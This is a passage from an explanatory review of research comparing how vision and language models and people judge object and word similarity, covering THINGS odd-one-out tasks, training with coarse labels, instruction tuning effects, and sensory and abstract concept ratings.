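The person chooses mainly by whether the objects are food, and the network mainly by how red they are. If the hammer were replaced with a ball as red as the strawberry and the tomato, the person would still pair the two foods with a probability of 0.96, but the network's probability of pairing them would fall to 0.58.

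Mahner and colleagues applied this test to 10 million real triplets. In a sizeable share of them, the network and people made the same choice but relied on quite different dimensions. People relied even more on semantic dimensions than the list of dimensions would suggest. Agreement on a set of triplets is therefore weak evidence that a model will agree with people when appearance and meaning favour different answers.

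The comparison may be unfair because VGG-16 learned to recognise objects, whereas the participants judged how similar objects were. People, too, may rely largely on visual features when they recognise objects. Mahner and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that the network would still be a poor model of the representations behind people's similarity judgements.

### Broad, fine and category-boundary distinctions

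Random triplets of THINGS objects mostly test broad distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset called Levels that also tests finer ones. For this dataset, 473 people judged triplets of ImageNet photographs, with five people per triplet. The researchers sampled from 717 broader groups of categories so that ImageNet's many dogs and birds would not dominate.

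The table shows results for seven vision models that were not trained on human similarity judgements. The examples are invented. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Type of triplet | Example | Models' match with people's majority choice | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three different categories | Beagle, trout, teapot | 36–57% | 62% |
| Fine: three pictures from one category | Three beagles | 46–63% | 66% |
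| Category boundary: two from one category, one from another | Two beagles, one teapot | 70–94% | 89% |

Models can score higher than the human agreement figure, which measures how often one person's answer matches the majority of the others. A model's score measures how often its answer matches the majority of everyone asked. If three of five people chose the same photograph in every triplet, a model that always chose it would score 100%, although each answer would have only 60% support. The best coarse score, 57%, is therefore further from the highest possible score than the human figure of 62% suggests. The same team later trained models on human-like similarity judgements, and these scored 66 to 69%.

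A vision transformer (ViT) trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories had the lowest coarse score. A larger version of this model had the highest score on category boundaries. Classification training rewards a model for separating beagles from both teapots and trout, but does not directly reward it for placing beagles closer to trout than to teapots. The smaller model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

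Fine distinctions were difficult for most of the models too. Six of the seven scored below 58%, while DINOv1, which learns from unlabelled photographs, scored 63%.

The models' uncertainty was also unlike people's. People tend to take longer over triplets they disagree on, so Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people's response times with how evenly each model's similarities were spread over the three pairs. The correlations were at most 0.18 for coarse triplets and 0.16 for fine ones, but ranged from 0.21 to 0.43 for category boundaries.

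### Which dimensions recur across models?

The visual bias in VGG-16 might suggest that vision models have few semantic dimensions in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found the reverse when they compared 162 models. They calculated each model's similarities among 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects and reduced them to 50 non-negative dimensions, which gave 8,100 dimensions in all. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners:

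universality = average of cos²(dimension, its match), over the other 161 models

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two dimensions across all the photographs. After a correction for chance, a score of 1 means that a dimension reappears exactly in every other model, and 0 means that it matches no better than chance. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas separate runs of the analysis on the same model agreed at about 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions were therefore far from identical across models.

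For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, online raters judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest values shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. They could identify no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a meaning, with or without a shared appearance. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at every level of universality.

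Architecture, model size, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data did not explain how universal a model's dimensions were. The training objective had some effect. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from pictures.

Models with more universal dimensions also predicted the human THINGS choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half by universality, the more universal half predicted 42% of human choices on average and the other half 37%. This difference is reliable, but both figures are low. The ceiling is about 67%, so the more universal half covers only about a quarter of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

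The less widely shared dimensions contribute as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones. A model can therefore share dimensions for animals and food with many other models and still judge similarity differently from people, because its other dimensions count equally. The shared dimensions may depend on the choice of models and pictures. Mahner and colleagues point out that all their models come from a field that builds systems for tasks people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects.

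### Training on a few broad labels

If classification training teaches models to separate categories without teaching them which categories belong together, training with broader labels should help them organise objects more as people do. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 labels with as few as two.

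Mehta and Bonner took an existing model's representations of the ImageNet photographs and found the direction along which these varied most. They split the photographs at the midpoint of this direction into two equal classes. Splitting them again along the next direction gave four classes, and a third split gave eight. With CLIP's representations, the first split roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes, and used RSA to compare the networks' representations with the human THINGS embedding.

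Networks trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than networks with the same architecture trained on all 1,000 categories. When the labels came from CLIP, the improvement held for 82% of the individual concepts and, on average, for all ten broad groups of objects. Networks trained on CLIP-based broad labels for only 10,000 photographs also did better than the 1,000-category network trained on about a million. The advantage also appeared in three newer architectures.

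The eight-class network also scored higher than every existing model in the comparison, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had all been trained on far more data. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these differences in score were statistically significant.

The CLIP labels may have carried over knowledge that CLIP gained from human captions, so Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These classes also gave better results than the 1,000 categories, though slightly worse than the CLIP labels. A network therefore doesn't need another model's labels to get these better results, but the handmade classes still reflect distinctions that matter to people.

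RSA may itself favour broad labels, because a model can score highly by separating large groups while ignoring the differences within them. Checking concepts one at a time only partly addresses this, because the score for "dog" depends on its similarity to all 1,853 other objects, most of which are not animals. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people also recognise much finer categories, which would require further learning.

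### Geometric concepts

People also have abstract concepts, such as parallel lines or symmetry. Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), gave eight models an odd-one-out test of 43 such concepts. Each item has six simple drawings, only five of which show the concept. Unlike a THINGS triplet, each item has a correct answer.

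Dehaene and colleagues devised the test in 2006 for the Mundurucu, an indigenous Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling. Wang and Varma took each model's choice to be the drawing with the lowest average similarity to the other five.

| Group or model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Western adults | 85% |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49% |
| ViT | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% |
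| Western children aged 3 to 6 | 38% |
| EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and the ViT version of CLIP | 38% each |
| ResNet-50 version of CLIP | 33% |
| ALIGN, also trained on captions | 24% |
| Random guessing | 17% |

One item is worth about two percentage points, so many of the differences between models amount to only one or two items. The gap between the best models and adults is much larger. Symmetry was especially difficult, and no model scored above 33% on its three items.

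The two best models, ViT and DINOv2, scored high and low on much the same kinds of concepts as the young children. Their scores across seven groups of concepts correlated with the children's at 0.93 and 0.91, and with Western adults' at 0.64 and 0.61. Seven groups are too few to show that the models and the children solve the problems in the same way.

Models trained on captions did worst overall, although captions seemed to help with sports equipment. Wang and Varma suggest that matching pictures with captions teaches a model little about patterns that are hard to put into words. The kind of training that brings a model closer to people may therefore depend on which concepts researchers test.

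### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Newer and larger vision models have not consistently matched human choices better. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that DINOv2 matched 51% of human choices on THINGS, compared with 47% for the older DINOv1, but DINOv2 did worse on the fine distinctions in Levels. Of three sizes of ViT trained on ImageNet, the smallest matched 39% of the THINGS choices and the two larger ones 35%. These scores may be slightly too low because they rely on dot products, and the team's 2022 study found that cosine similarity nearly always gave similar or better results.

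Muttenthaler and colleagues also used Levels to test Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose Google models that process images and text. At every level, the Gemini models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. They scored well below the models the team had trained on human-like similarity judgements.

The newest models in these comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DINOv3, date from 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. These may well match people better, but their capability alone is not a strong reason to expect it. Among the vision models, neither size nor classification accuracy predicted agreement with people, and an eight-class network similar in design to AlexNet, from 2012, scored higher than DINOv3.

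## Do language models judge similarity as people do?

Language models match people's similarity judgements much more often than guessing would, but less often than people match one another. The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Some models barely beat chance when they answer immediately, but match more than half of people's choices when they reason first.

### Two models in place of 12,340 people

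Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same 4.7 million THINGS triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition, while Gemini received the photographs. Both models had to choose first and explain afterwards. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, close to zero.

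Du and colleagues then fitted a SPoSE embedding to each model's choices. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, but the team kept 66 to match the human embedding, so the models and humans have the same number of dimensions by design.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the system's own held-out choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
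| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories (chance is about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95 to 99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Each model's embedding gets about 74% of the way from chance to its ceiling, compared with 91% for the human embedding, so the 66 dimensions summarise the models' choices less completely than people's. The models' ceilings, which the researchers estimated by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each with the same prompt, are also surprisingly low. ChatGPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent with itself as different people are with one another, even though a model should give almost the same answer every time at a temperature near zero.

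Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three embeddings. The models also had narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Some of Gemini's dimensions split or merged human ones. For example, its "insect-related" dimension combined the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting". Most of the dimensions found only in people concerned colour and shape, such as "red", "black" and "tubular". Gemini did have a few dimensions for shape and texture.

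The counts of 31 and 42 depend on the correlation threshold. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. With a threshold of 0.2, or 4% of the variance, Du and colleagues found that all three systems shared 38 dimensions. However, SPoSE does not produce meaningful dimensions from just any data, since Du and colleagues could not interpret the results when they applied it to random representations.

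They also compared the embeddings with brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. In an RSA comparison across the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. Nobody had made odd-one-out judgements about these photographs, so they estimated the dimension values from the features of CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures. Some of the match with the brain may therefore come from CLIP, although CLIP's own embedding matched it less closely than Gemini's.

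### Predictable choices and human choices

An embedding can predict a model's choices well even if those choices are nothing like people's. For example, a system that compared objects only by weight would be highly predictable but often disagree with people. The similar scores for Gemini (63.4%) and humans (64.1%) are therefore not evidence that Gemini chooses as people do.

Du and colleagues tested agreement with people separately, using all the triplets of 48 objects. They correlated each model's similarity matrix with the human one and corrected for noise in both:

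corrected correlation = r(model, people) / √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

Here r(model, model) is the correlation between matrices from two halves of the model's choices, and r(people, people) is the same for people. If the raw correlation were 0.60 and these two correlations were 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected correlation would be 0.71. By this measure, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini were closer to people than the vision models in the comparison were. GPT-4 still differed notably from people in a small check on 2,171 triplets.

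Similarity matrices can hide disagreements about individual triplets. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on single choices instead. The study gave photographs to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, and compared their answers with 453,642 human choices. The noise ceiling was 68.7%.

| Model | Match with people when answering at once | Match with people when reasoning first |
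|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% |

When the models reasoned before answering, their scores rose by 12 to 18 percentage points, even though the models and photographs were the same. The scores for immediate answers therefore greatly understate the models' ability to judge the objects. They are also misleading about the effect of model size, because the largest model did worst when it answered immediately and best when it reasoned first.

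Two other models that reasoned before answering, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, scored 56.6% and 55.8% on a sixth of the same choices. Qwen2.5-VL's score is about two-thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling. Centaur, a language model trained on people's behaviour in psychology experiments, matched 52.0% of the choices in the full set. On the 48 objects, Qwen2.5-VL's similarities correlated with people's at 0.73 and Centaur's at 0.65.

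Du and colleagues suggested that prompts emphasising particular properties, such as "red", could make a model's choices more like people's. E and colleagues tested a version of this on the smallest Qwen3-VL model by adding to the prompt for each triplet which of the 66 human dimensions had probably mattered most to the person. The model's score fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Giving it all 66 dimensions to choose from made little difference (52.7%). Failure to pick out the relevant property therefore does not fully explain the model's errors.

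*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 500 THINGS triplets with photographs. The 23 closed models, which people can use but not download, included recent ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten of the 23 scored higher than CLIP, the best of 15 vision models at 49.8%. The other 13 did not, so a recent general-purpose model may still match people no better than a much older vision model. With only 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so no single comparison between a closed model and CLIP is reliable.

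None of the seven small open models in the study beat 39%, the score for always naming the same position. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the information in these models' vision components reaches their answers. The Qwen3-VL results suggest that one reason is the limit on answer length. The open models could write only about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the closed models designed to reason had room to do so. The open models also had at most 8 billion parameters, so answer length may not explain the whole difference.

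Athreya and Malladi compare the scores with the 86.3% ceiling for one person repeating a triplet. That standard is too high when the target is a different person's answer.

### Do human-like concepts "emerge naturally"?

Du and colleagues say that human-like object concepts emerge naturally in these models. This is fair in the sense that nobody had fitted ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini to the THINGS judgements. But after both models learned to predict text, their developers trained them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. The results therefore cannot show whether learning to predict text is enough to produce human-like concepts.

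Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by using base models, which have learned only to predict the next token. They gave the models a reverse dictionary task. Each prompt contained several definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. For example, "a small ax with a short handle" should lead to "hatchet". They recorded the activations at the final arrow, just before the model produced the word, and treated them as the model's representation of the concept.

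The main model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, gave the right word for 89% of the THINGS definitions when the prompt contained 24 examples. To check that it was not copying, Xu and colleagues included the new definition among the examples with a false label, such as a random letter. When the mislabeled definition was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word.

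The similarity structure was also stable. Two sets of representations, one made with 24 examples and the other with 120, had similarities that correlated at 0.97. A model could, of course, be stable without being human-like, so Xu and colleagues compared the representations with several kinds of human data:

| Test | Llama 3 | FastText | DeConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human THINGS choices (ceiling 67.7%) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
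| Correlation with ratings of 999 word pairs | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| THINGS objects assigned to the right one of 23 categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. DeConf combines similar lists of numbers with WordNet, a database in which people have arranged word meanings by category. The word-pair ratings distinguish similarity from mere association, such as that between coffee and a cup. Llama 3's advantage was greatest on these ratings.

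Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the representations to place objects on a scale. To rank animals by size, they subtracted the representation of an ant from that of a whale and measured how far along the resulting direction the other animals lay. Across 52 combinations of category and property, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The representations also predicted brain activity, especially in higher visual areas, in three people looking at pictures.

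A base model can therefore learn much of the human similarity structure from text alone, but this doesn't show that it arrives at human categories independently. People wrote the text, and they constantly recorded in it how they classify things. For example, encyclopedias class lions as cats, recipes list vegetables together, and shops sell hats with scarves. Even FastText, which uses little more than which words appear near each other, gets about 30% of the way from chance to the ceiling on the THINGS choices.

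The prompts added further information about categories. ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3 both received definitions like WordNet's for a lion, a "large gregarious predatory feline". This may be why ChatGPT-3.5's embedding sorted objects into categories better than Gemini's, even though fewer of its dimensions resembled human ones. It may also explain some of Llama 3's advantage over FastText, which received only the word. DeConf, which also draws on WordNet, came within three percentage points of Llama 3 on the THINGS choices.

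"Learnable from human text" would be more accurate than "emerge naturally". To show that prediction alone leads to human-like categories, researchers would need to train a model on text that does not already classify things, and little ordinary text qualifies. Xu and colleagues also caution that models may not use these representations when they generate text in the usual way.

### The effects of tuning and scale

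Studdiford and colleagues investigated which properties of a language model predict human-like judgements. They tested 77 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 anchored questions about 128 THINGS concepts. The researchers then compared each resulting embedding with the human embedding using Procrustes R², where 1 is a perfect match. The highest score was 0.49, for a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

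Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. Tuned models scored an estimated 0.13 higher than untuned ones with similar properties, though the effect varied widely:

| Model | R² before tuning | R² after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
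| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's, but tuning may mainly improve the model's ability to answer the question. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it often continues a question with something other than a considered answer, the embedding fitted to its answers will be mostly noise. Consistent with this, models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also had more human-like embeddings (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 3's activations matched 52% of human choices without any tuning, so a base model can already have much of the human-like structure. But prompted answers and activations do not always agree. A direct test would compare the activations of the same models before and after tuning.

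OLMo 2's scores rose mainly in the first two stages of tuning. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.30 before tuning, 0.39 after training on example answers and 0.41 after training on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made almost no difference. In the 7-billion version, the first two stages raised the score from 0.18 to 0.36, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.24.

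Larger models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.45), but parameter count did not help predict scores once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for the models' other properties. Models with wider layers still scored higher, as did those that can take in longer texts. Size is still relevant, because widening the layers is one of the main ways to add parameters.

Within the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, size helped up to a few billion parameters and made little difference after that. The tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.09 with 270 million parameters, 0.44 with 4 billion, 0.43 with 12 billion and 0.46 with 27 billion. Gemma 2 scored 0.32 with 2 billion parameters, 0.44 with 9 billion and 0.43 with 27 billion.

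Attention heads are the components that let a model combine information from different words. Their size had a modest correlation with the scores on its own (0.30), but no significant effect when the researchers considered all the properties together. The full analysis therefore does not support the claim in the study's abstract that attention head size is one of the strongest predictors. Models trained on images as well as text scored no higher than text-only models, and slightly lower after adjusting for the other properties, although the study included few image-trained models.

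All these results are correlations among models that differ in many ways, including undisclosed differences in their training text. But when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the study with 213 emotion words instead of everyday objects, tuning and layer width again predicted higher scores.

### Benchmarks, words and pictures

A model's scores on standard tests only roughly predict how human-like its judgements are. The best predictor was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, where scores had a correlation of 0.74 with R². The correlation was 0.71 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with much lower scores had more human-like embeddings.

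FastText did notably well in the same comparison, although it is far smaller than any of the language models and cannot answer questions. The researchers could use its word embeddings directly, but they had to reconstruct each language model's embedding from answers that consisted only of an item's name. If quick answers understate what these models can tell about objects, as they did for Qwen3-VL, relying on them would put the language models at a disadvantage.

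People saw photographs, but the models in this study received only names, some of which are ambiguous. Someone who sees a photograph of a mouse knows it is the animal, while a model that reads "mouse" might take it to mean a computer mouse. Other ambiguous names included "fly", "tank" and "bow". Studdiford and colleagues found that concepts whose names have more meanings matched the human embedding less well.

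People also judge similarity somewhat differently from words than from pictures, which may explain some of the gap between people and text-only models. But it cannot explain the gap for models that received the photographs. The best of these matched 57% of people's choices in E and colleagues' tests, where the ceiling was 69%.

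## Which human concepts do language models represent differently?

Language models and people give similar ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is. They agree less about how exciting a word is, which movements it involves and how typical an item is of its category. Some differences depend on the task. Recent models answer fairly well when researchers ask directly whether a word relates to emotion, but when the models describe abstract concepts freely, they mention emotions less often than people do.

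### The senses and the body

People may understand a description partly by simulating the experience, using representations of sensations, movements and feelings. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tests this hypothesis in models. A model trained only on text has no such experience to simulate, so any information it has about the smell of a flower must come from what people have written.

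Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for the properties this affects. They used two collections of human word ratings that share 4,442 English words. In the first, 829 people rated words on seven properties that do not refer directly to the senses: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much in control it makes a person feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

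Four models answered the same questions. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers reworded the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then tested whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's significantly less than two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table counts the properties for which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

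| Type of property | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decline is clear, although GPT-4 still met the standard on 13 of the 18 properties. The standard is lenient. A model that always gave the average human rating would agree with an individual more closely than another individual does, because averages are less noisy than one person's answers. The sensory and motor comparisons used far fewer pairs of people, but this cannot explain the decline because it makes a shortfall harder to detect.

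The division is less clear in the average ratings. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for both valence and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, 0.66 for hand and arm actions, 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance. GPT-4 therefore matched people better on touch than on arousal or dominance, which are supposedly easier.

Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare how far apart models and people placed words, based on all the properties of one type together. For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory properties than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor properties. For the two Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for both sensory and motor properties. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe movements in writing, or that motor knowledge may depend more on having a body, and the ratings are compatible with either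 explanation.

### Colour, pitch and taste from text

Text contains much information about how sensations relate to one another. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, based on text descriptions. Colours, for example, were given as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

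| Stimuli | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (25 tones) | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness (8 tones) | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour (14 colours) | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants (16 recordings) | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste (10 flavours) | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (12 instruments) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Some of the low scores reflect noise in the human data. For consonants, two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4's score of 0.57 leaves little room for improvement.

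The models also reproduced some finer details of human perception. Western listeners hear tones an octave apart as unusually similar, and the models' similarity ratings rose at that interval. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced a colour wheel.

Pitch, loudness and colour all lie on physical scales, so a model can rate them partly by comparing numbers. Textbooks also describe octaves and colour wheels, and GPT-4 referred to octaves, frequency ratios and hue when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. Scores were much lower for tastes and instruments, which have no such simple scale.

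*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) tested colour more strictly, using a method that must match the colours without labels. The study used judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision. In the 2023 version of the study, GPT-4's table of dissimilarities looked very similar to the table from people with typical colour vision. The researchers also calculated tables from two standard colour formulas to check whether the models might simply be applying one.

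Language also affects how models divide up colours. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colours, had it choose names for them in English and Russian, and compared its choices with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In Russian, GPT-4 most often chose the light-blue word for 33 colours and the dark-blue word for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must have come from the words. In English, GPT-4 most often chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

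These results are compatible with the shortfall that Xu and colleagues found, because the studies tested different things. A model may represent orange as lying between red and yellow without capturing how much people rely on sight when they think of a particular thing. It also may not use colour when it compares objects. In Du and colleagues' study, most of the human dimensions missing from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini concerned colour and shape.

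People's descriptions also leave out some of what they see. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* found that the similarity structure of people's visual judgements of materials matched that of their verbal descriptions for broad categories, but not for individual items. A model that learned everything in such descriptions would still lack some of this visual information.

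### Excitement, sound and small words

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) chose 695 English words that children learn early, because many of these words depend on knowledge of the physical and social world. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 rated the words on 21 features, ten times each.

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily a body can interact with a thing, but at less than 0.45 for arousal. The correlations were also poor for iconicity, meaning how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "zigzag". People rated iconicity after saying the word aloud, which a text model cannot do.

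The models had difficulty with only some questions about the body. They could tell that a person can easily handle a spoon but not a cloud, which follows from what kind of thing each is. They did much worse at judging how strongly a word involves the head or torso. In the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), Hagihara attributes the successes to the information about the world that people implicitly put into language.

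The models' ratings differed most from people's for function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. People rate "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models rated all function words low in concreteness. Averaged over the features, correlations between model and human ratings were 0.13 to 0.21 lower for function words than for other word classes.

Even a high correlation can be misleading, because it only measures how similarly the model and people order the words. GPT-4o-mini rated how easily adults can interact with the things that words name. Its ranking was similar to people's (correlation 0.83), but its ratings were spread quite differently along the scale.

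Such errors matter if psychologists use a model's ratings in place of people's. Hagihara and Miyazawa compared how human and model ratings correlate with the age at which children learn each word. When the ratings measured how strongly a word is associated with babies, the correlation was −0.29 for people and −0.52 for GPT-4o. When they measured arousal, it was near zero for people (−0.03), −0.25 for GPT-4o and +0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that the models' correlations might be stronger only because the human ratings are noisier. But that noise cannot explain why the two models' correlations for arousal have opposite signs. Giving the models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as examples did not clearly help.

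Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, made a similar comparison in Mandarin. Twenty people and five models rated 766 nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including perception, space, causality, emotion and animacy. The researchers then compared which dimensions tended to go together in the human and model ratings. In this respect, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all more human-like than GPT-3.5.

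Agreement with people rose significantly from the smallest model to the largest on every dimension except emotion and animacy, eight of the ten. (The models were ordered by outside estimates of their size, because OpenAI has not published the sizes.) Agreement on emotion may have had little room to improve. The emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, much like valence, on which GPT-3.5's ratings had already correlated with people's at 0.90 in Xu and colleagues' study.

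Hong and colleagues also used the ratings to analyse brain recordings from a storyteller and 22 listeners. They measured how much each rated dimension helped predict the listeners' brain activity from the storyteller's. Human and model ratings both improved the predictions, but their results differed, most of all for animacy, emotion and socialness. A model's ratings may therefore match people's on how positive a word is but still miss something about emotion that matters in the brain.

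### What comes to mind for abstract concepts

A rating scale specifies which property the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) instead let 21 models choose, asking them to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity.

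Another language model sorted the answers into four types: sensory and motor, internal states and emotions, social, and verbal associations. For each type, the researchers correlated its share of the tested model's answers with its share of people's answers across all the nouns. The four correlations averaged 0.37 for the best model, while they would average about 0.97 between two groups of people.

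All the models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer internal states and emotions. They gave about the same overall share of sensory and motor properties as people, but often gave them for different words than people did. Models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

A second experiment, with 236 abstract words that needed no translation, gave a similar result of 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Translation could account for some of the gap in the first experiment, where the original participants had answered in German and the models received English translations. Sorting three models' answers by hand instead of automatically changed the average correlation by only 0.014, so the automatic sorting did not cause the gap.

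The gap was much smaller when the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, with prompts of the form "I relate this word to emotion". The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise these dimensions but do not draw on them as people do when answering freely. Part of the difference may come from how developers train models to answer. A model trained to be informative may interpret a request for properties as asking for something like a definition.

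Chlapanis and colleagues also found traces of the dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components, few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, the best component had a correlation with human ratings between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the best of many candidates.

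### Typical members and compact categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of more than 40 language models with human categories and typicality ratings. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s.

The researchers first tested whether the models separate the same categories as people. They grouped each model's representations with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item lies close to the centre of its cluster. They then compared these clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. The models averaged about 0.45 with the fixed representations they assign to words at the start, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million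 parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

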